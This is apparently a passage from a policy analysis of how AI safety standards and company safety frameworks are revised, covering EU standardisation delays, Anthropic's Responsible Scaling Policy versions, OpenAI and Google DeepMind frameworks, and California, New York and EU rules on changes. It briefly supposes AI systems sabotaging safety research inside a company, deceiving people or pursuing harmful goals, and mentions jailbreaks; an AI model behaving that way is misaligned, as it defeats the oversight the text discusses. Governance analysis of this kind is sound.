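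The Commission also argued that it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Several of its officials can log in to the committee's online platform, although the Commission doesn't receive the minutes directly. This access lets it follow the discussions closely enough to meet its duty of detailed monitoring, but the public cannot check how well it does so.

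Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission again in April 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but found that important questions about transparency remained. Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists, a question the Commission had treated as settled in its favour.

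Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

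The inquiry did not change the rules on access. The Commission can ignore suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC were not the subject of the inquiry. The proposed new regulation on standardisation is a better opportunity for change, because legislators could use it to require standards bodies to publish affiliations and minutes.

### The remaining drafts and the new deadlines

Apart from EN 18286, the requested standards were at very different stages at the end of 2025. ETUC gave these details:

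| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected to open on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected to open on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft due that month, with an enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Risk management | Working group aiming to finish the draft by mid-December |
| Cybersecurity | Extensive redrafting after a review by the Commission |
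| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

None of these had become a harmonised standard by late October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models can use a code of practice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

Legislators have responded to the delay by changing the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the rules for high-risk systems once standards and other support were available, or on fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 if they were still missing. Until those dates, the start of a law would have depended partly on the progress of a private committee, and anyone able to slow JTC 21 down could have postponed the law as well. The final amendment drops the link to standards and keeps only the fixed dates. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744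 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, cites the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become a heavier burden than expected. The European Parliament lists the dates that now apply:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models and governance, and most penalties |
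| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and transparency duties for some generative systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education |
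| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The amendment gave the committee 16 more months by delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which would have applied from August 2026, but approval could take most of that time. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to the publication of its reference in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to give companies a presumption of conformity when the rules for recruitment software begin to apply. Skipping the formal vote would save time, so JTC 21 will be under pressure to do so even when comments call for changes.

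## How AI companies change their own safety frameworks

An AI company can revise its safety framework without a public enquiry or a vote by outsiders. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) introduced it as a commitment to a framework "that will evolve over time", and by July 2026 the company had issued nine versions. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a changelog and, for most of the smaller revisions, a redline marking the changes.

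| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between full evaluations, less prescriptive testing, first threshold for automated AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower protection against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the earlier commitment to pause |
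| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold reworded again; new rules for risk reports |

The policy page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

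### Who can change the policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that is designed to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to choose some of Anthropic's directors. These roles were the same in the 2024 version.

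Anthropic's executives can't rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without the board, so they are more constrained than Rex, the absolute monarch H. L. A. Hart imagined. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but the trust has no veto, so the board could approve a weaker security requirement over its objection. The trust's influence over who sits on the board may matter more than its right to be consulted, although replacing directors is a slow way to oppose a single edit.

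Customers, governments and independent researchers have no formal role in these changes, but they can have some influence. Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 of its framework clarified two passages after readers commented on them. This influence is much weaker than what participants have under rough consensus at the IETF, where technical objections need an answer.

The people who propose changes also interpret the existing text. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide how to resolve unintended ambiguities, and the company would try to clarify them in the next update. An executive can therefore choose a reading of an unclear requirement and later propose wording to match it. In version 3.4, the officer is still responsible for judgement calls on interpretation.

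### How much notice the public gets

In 2024 Anthropic promised to update the public version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "before any changes take effect". By version 3.4, it was promising to publish an update "prior to or on its effective date". The company can now weaken a requirement and start following the weaker version on the day it publishes the change.

Anthropic's 2026 wording no longer guarantees outsiders a chance to read a change and object before it applies, as the 2024 wording did. That chance could have been brief, because the 2024 wording set no minimum number of days and Anthropic could have published a change the evening before. Neither version commits the company to releasing a draft or answering comments, whereas NIST is giving the public two months to comment on its new framework.

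Anthropic didn't list this edit in its changelog. The entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanatory post, which doesn't mention the edit either. The company promises to record the differences between versions, but it has published no redline for 3.0, the revision for which readers most needed one. A redline would have been long and hard to read, but it would have let people check whether the summary left anything out.

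### A late evaluation and a longer interval

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models thoroughly at least every three months. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. It said the extra time had helped its teams with elicitation, or getting a model to show everything it can do. The new version clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months.

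The company reported other shortfalls at the same time. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. The team had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage in the policy may have required an update.

Anthropic had also planned to design its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. But in one area, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish that buffer. In Version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts because it considered the science too immature to support a precise figure.

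In both cases, Anthropic failed to meet a requirement and then relaxed it. That can be the right response, because a team that rushes to meet a deadline may miss an ability it would have found with a slower test, and a buffer that nobody can measure gives false confidence. Anthropic also kept another trigger for thorough testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute, so after a large jump in ability, testing would not have to wait six months.

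But being three days late is weak evidence for doubling the interval. A company that needed slightly more time could have added two weeks. The changelog's argument, that frequent testing had left too little time for better methods, is stronger. Outsiders could not assess it because they did not know how much more time would improve the tests or how much the models could change between tests.

Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure. Outsiders might not otherwise have known about the three days, and a developer that doesn't report its failures could look more reliable than one that does. The company also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better.

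### Protection against insiders

The next year, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before it took effect. Its policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

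| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risks that Anthropic would mitigate | Most insider risk | Basic insider risk |
| Insiders outside the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require unusual skill. Suppose an engineer who maintains those systems copies the weights to sell to a criminal group. Under version 2.0, the standard covered employees in general, and the exception for state-compromised insiders wouldn't have applied to this engineer. Version 2.2 excludes the engineer from the standard because of the access that makes the theft possible.

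Anthropic changed the requirement in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. It first had to meet the requirement eight days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that relatively few employees could steal a model. It also argued that the main risk from automated AI research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

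This argument could justify a lower requirement, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic noticed the problem only a week before the deadline. It also leaves out that the two routes may be connected, since one insider who sold or published the weights could give many users access to a model without safeguards. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. If it would have, the edit avoided a breach. Otherwise, the company could have activated ASL-3 under the old wording and changed it later without raising the same suspicion.

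### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic originally presented pausing as central to the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if it couldn't meet the required safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the next level up, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

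The commitment was partly implied for more capable models. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, but it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers could reasonably conclude that it would stop if it reached such a level without adequate safeguards.

A footnote in version 2.0 also said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The commitment was therefore conditional from the start, although readers of the main text alone could easily have missed this.

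Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this arrangement with two lists. One contains the measures the company plans to take whatever others do, and the other contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

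Anthropic acknowledged in the same text that this situation had not yet arisen. The old footnote would have required it to point to a particular rival's behaviour before lowering its safeguards. The rewrite removed the general commitment in advance because Anthropic considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no single company could provide some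 of the security its later models might need. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure of its policy and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply. It rejected that option because easy definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since outsiders would have been less likely to notice an easy definition than an openly abandoned commitment.

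Some duties to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They apply to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
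| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall approach to reducing risk |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

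Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models. One competitor has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations exists.

The burden of proof has therefore moved. Until 2026, the safeguards applied unless Anthropic invoked an exception because of a competitor. Now Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and if it is uncertain, it may continue. Version 3.1 added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which allows a pause but does not require one.

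### Redefining automated AI research

Anthropic has also repeatedly changed the point at which it considers AI research dangerously automated. Such automation could speed up the development of better AI systems so much that new risks appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or one year of growth in effective compute equals two years at the 2018–2024 average |
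| 2.1 | The same tests become separate thresholds with different safeguards |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | The doubling means faster progress in AI capabilities overall, not more productive researchers |
| 3.4 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or overall progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating |

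Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. Because progress compounds, the gains from the two years multiply. In version 3.4's example, normal growth is ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, not 18-fold. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, from a 4.2-fold increase in computation, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after the main training. Doubling that rate would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

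The July 2026 edit dealt with a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress without AI assistance would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI tools brought it back up to the usual ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, from one threefold gain a year to two. Anthropic decided this shouldn't count, because progress would only be continuing at its old pace. Under version 3.4, the rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them.

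That reasoning makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump if chips became plentiful again. An outsider worried about this dependence would have wanted a lower threshold, and version 3.4 acknowledges that adding one might be sensible.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed one of the policy's clearest thresholds, the level of an entry-level researcher, as the company's models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The company had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models before it removed the threshold, so the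 risk still received attention.

In November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the version 3.4 threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts both, so the company did not wait until the acceleration was obvious. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept moving the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

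However, the consequences of crossing the threshold had changed too. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop theft by states, and a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of AI systems pursuing harmful goals. If it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, it would have had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Under version 3.4, security at roughly that level is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It may do all of this well, but failing to meet the old requirements would no longer oblige it to restrict deployment or scaling.

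### Changes that strengthened oversight

Some of the 2026 revisions gave people outside the company's management more power. Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it describes the dangers of its models and states whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any report and approve or reject the reviewers. The board is only consulted on the choice of reviewers.

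Under version 3.4, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and can publish their criticisms, provided they protect confidential information. A review is compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can decide for itself that the public version omits such information.

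The timing limits what a review can achieve. Reviewers receive Anthropic's report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. They then have thirty days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, but it hasn't committed to this. Reviewers can embarrass the company with their comments, but they cannot stop a release.

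The trust can veto a Risk Report in one important case. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a useful check on the competitor argument behind version 3.0. But the trust is only consulted when Anthropic amends the policy, so the board could remove this veto over the trust's objection.

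Staff also have better ways to report breaches. In 2024 they could report them anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. They can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and the board gets an update every quarter.

Other changes loosened the rules or had mixed effects. Anthropic's changelog describes what it changed but doesn't label each entry as stricter or looser, which would show the direction at a glance:

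| Change in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|
| The trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers (3.2) | Stricter |
| The threshold for novel weapons covers harm comparable to COVID-19, not only harm far beyond it, but the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists (3.3) | Stricter on harm, apparently looser on ability |
| At least 200 employees get the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance (3.4) | Looser |
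| A Risk Report can describe the company's position up to 30 days before publication (3.4) | Looser |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has made a redaction (3.4) | Stricter, though it was already doing so |
| Different reviewers can examine different parts of a report (3.4) | Looser for anyone who expected one reviewer to see everything |

Anthropic gave plausible reasons for loosening its rules. Sharing its most sensitive security information with every employee becomes riskier as the company grows, and it is hard to finish a report that must be accurate on the day it is published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section near the beginning on changes to the policy since the previous report. This is good practice because readers who want to know how dangerous the models are can also see whether the company has changed how it measures the danger.

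### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics object to a pattern more than to any single edit. Anthropic doubled the testing interval after missing it, narrowed the insider requirement eight days before it applied, and dropped its pause commitment before reaching the levels at which a pause would have hurt it most. If a company relaxes its rules whenever they are about to constrain it, outsiders can't rely on them, however sensible each explanation sounds. The dispute has continued. In November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company faced mounting criticism from an AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally.

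Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post the day it was released. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't match them. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

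The first part of this defence is accurate, as the 2024 footnote shows, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who relied on the main text. A warning in a footnote can make a later change permissible without making it fair to them, especially when the company had advertised the commitment to pause.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more favourable overall but had reservations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow. It welcomes the transparency added by the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

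The honesty argument depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have broken its promise under pressure, the public is better off knowing in advance. But a promise can also change what a company does. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content, because it needed them to comply with ASL-3. A company that expects to have to stop if its safeguards are late has a strong reason to finish them on time, and it has less reason once that consequence is removed.

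The roadmap is meant to supply the motivation through public goals, which are not binding but on which Anthropic reports its progress. One goal was to develop an automated method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that public goals can produce real work, but the test is limited because Anthropic chose the goal, expected with moderate confidence to achieve it and judged the result itself. A goal that conflicted with a profitable release would be a stronger test.

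### The pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) put the initial delay at six weeks. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

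The policy does not appear to have required this. The two duties to delay in version 3.4 depend on Anthropic having a clear lead or on all its relevant competitors being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as voluntary, unilateral first steps towards the principles Amodei wants in legislation, which include speed limits on self-improving AI. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

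The pause weakens the claim that Anthropic gave up its formal commitment because it would never accept a delay. It also shows that the policy is now a poor guide to what the company will do. Someone reading version 3.4 in October could not have predicted the pause, and the document doesn't specify what would have to happen for the pause to end. Anthropic updated its policy page two days after the announcement and left version 3.4 in place, so it can resume releases without amending the policy.

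Delaying general release also addresses only some of the risks in the policy. It temporarily prevents the public from misusing a new model. But the threshold that Anthropic announced it had met in November concerns AI systems doing research inside the company, where they may be in use long before customers get access.

Nolan reported that the company's shares rose on the news. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a short delay. If so, competitive pressure may be a weaker reason not to commit to pausing than Anthropic assumed in February. Investors' tolerance would be tested much harder by a long pause while rivals released better models.

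### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors followed with their own frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies substantially revised their frameworks in 2025.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
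| Who decides on changes | The board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company, with internal councils overseeing how it applies the framework |
| Record of changes | Changelog, old versions and some redlines | Changelog in an appendix | Posts summarising the main changes |
| If competitors lack safeguards | No duty to delay unless there is evidence about competitors | May lower its safeguards under four conditions | May decide not to adopt some measures |

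OpenAI gives its executives more power over changes to its safety framework than Anthropic does. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, executives can only propose a change, and the board has to approve it. The difference matters less if directors usually defer to the chief executive, and neither company publishes enough about its board's discussions to show how often that happens.

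OpenAI's 2025 framework has the most detailed competitor clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can reduce its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

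Because OpenAI must announce the change publicly, its use of this clause is easier to check than a private decision to lower a standard. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is less reassuring, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of a careless rival. If that rival has no safeguards against misuse in biology, even a weak filter would meet the requirement. The main protection would then have to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

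In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It said their value to society depends on other companies adopting them too, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. A year later, Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but it was more specific and listed situations in which it would have to delay.

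These clauses could reinforce one another. Suppose each of the three companies would keep strict safeguards if the others did, but each suspects that another is about to relax its own. OpenAI would have to confirm its suspicion before acting, but Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors would lapse as soon as it lacked strong evidence that they were careful. All three could end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted. Publishing detailed evidence about safeguards, and letting outsiders verify it, would make that less likely.

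Companies can also change which dangers their frameworks cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its framework and chose to handle it through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which covers AI systems that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in dangerous situations. Each company decided through its own internal process and did not have to reconcile its decision with the other's.

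## Laws that control changes to company frameworks

California and the EU have begun to regulate how the largest AI developers revise their safety frameworks, and New York will join them on 1 January 2027. A developer that weakens its framework may now have to publish the new text, give reasons or notify a regulator, but it still doesn't need anyone's permission.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic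 risks. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review doesn't have to result in changes. After a "material modification", the company must "clearly and conspicuously publish the modified frontier AI framework and a justification" within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company updates it. Because the company has to comply with its own framework, this description can be binding. If a company promised in its framework to give a month's notice of every change, it could face a penalty for giving no notice.

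The Act lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it and requires no advance notice, so a company could follow a weaker rule for almost a month before outsiders knew about it. Anthropic's promise to publish an update on or before its effective date is stricter. The Act also doesn't specify which version a company must comply with before it publishes the change. If a company weakens its testing rules and releases a model under the new rules ten days later, before publishing them, anyone who checks the framework on its website will see a breach, but the company can reply that the framework had already changed.

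SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a company could publish a long analysis or just say that its competitors have no such rule. The company doesn't have to mark what changed or keep the old version online, so readers may need to save their own copies. It can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

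A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Weakening a framework isn't a violation in itself. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

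### What counts as a material modification

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "material modification" isn't one of them, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. In other areas of American law, information is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important to a decision. A court might borrow that test, but it would first have to decide whether the reasonable person is a customer, an investor or someone exposed to the risk.

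Some changes would be material on any reading. For example, a company might delete its framework's promise that outside experts will test every model before release to see whether it can help people make biological weapons. Customers and regulators would want to know about that change, so the company would have to publish a justification.

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much harder to classify. The framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards although it had reached the threshold. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, which on OpenAI's reading did not require the safeguards for a high cybersecurity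 risk alone. But it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

If OpenAI had always meant this, the clarification changed nothing and needed no justification. But if a reasonable reader would have understood the old wording as the Midas Project did, the clarification exempted some models from a safeguard and left customers with less to rely on. Both sides can make a plausible case because the original wording was unclear.

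OpenAI also put its clarification in a safety report about one model. SB 53 requires a company to justify modifications to its framework, but it doesn't mention new interpretations published in other documents. A court should probably treat an interpretation that removes a safeguard as a modification, since a company could otherwise avoid justifying the change by publishing it in a different document.

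Another weak point is that the Act doesn't specify whether to add gradual changes together. A company might cut its minimum for expert testing from 100 hours to 90, then to 80, and so on down to 30, and each cut could look minor.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make annual recommendations on the definitions of the three terms that determine which models and developers the Act covers. "Material modification" is not one of them, and no agency can define it by regulation. Its meaning will probably depend on which cases the Attorney General brings.

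### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must comply with their published frameworks, review them annually and republish them with a justification after "material" changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* puts the amendment's deadline for republishing at 30 days.

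The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's main addition is a regulator with the power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's Department of Financial Services as having broad authority. If that authority extends to the rules on frameworks, the department could define a material change without waiting for a lawsuit. A company that publishes one framework for both states might then follow New York's definition in California too.

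### What the EU code requires when a framework changes

The EU's code of practice has more detailed rules. Its safety chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most advanced models on the EU market. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it meets the AI Act.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. This applies to "any update", so a signatory can't avoid it by calling a change immaterial. The signatory must also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming an update.

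The code also requires signatories to reassess their frameworks every twelve months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident could be one such ground. In the assessment, the company must record any times it didn't follow the framework, and why. If these create a risk of further failures, it must plan how to fix the problem.

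| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Material modifications | Any update |
| What the company must provide | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | New text, changelog, version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |

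The European public may learn less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore explain a weaker security rule fully to the AI Office but publish only one general sentence about it. SB 53 has the opposite weakness, because companies must keep the parts they redact for five years but the Attorney General does not automatically get access to them.

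Signatories also have to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as the protection of model weights, but sets no minimum level of protection. A company that replaced good security with mediocre security and explained why could satisfy SB 53 and still break its commitment under the code.

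### How the code itself will change

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders. They would also allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

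According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission's AI Office is expected to coordinate updates to the code at least every two years, so the first would come by about the summer of 2027. New technology, emerging risks or experience with enforcement could prompt changes.

The AI Office can also influence the code's meaning between updates, because signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter according to the Office's guidance. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk gives companies a checklist of risk responsibilities. A company that moves one of these responsibilities to another part of the organisation may have to update its framework and notify the AI Office.

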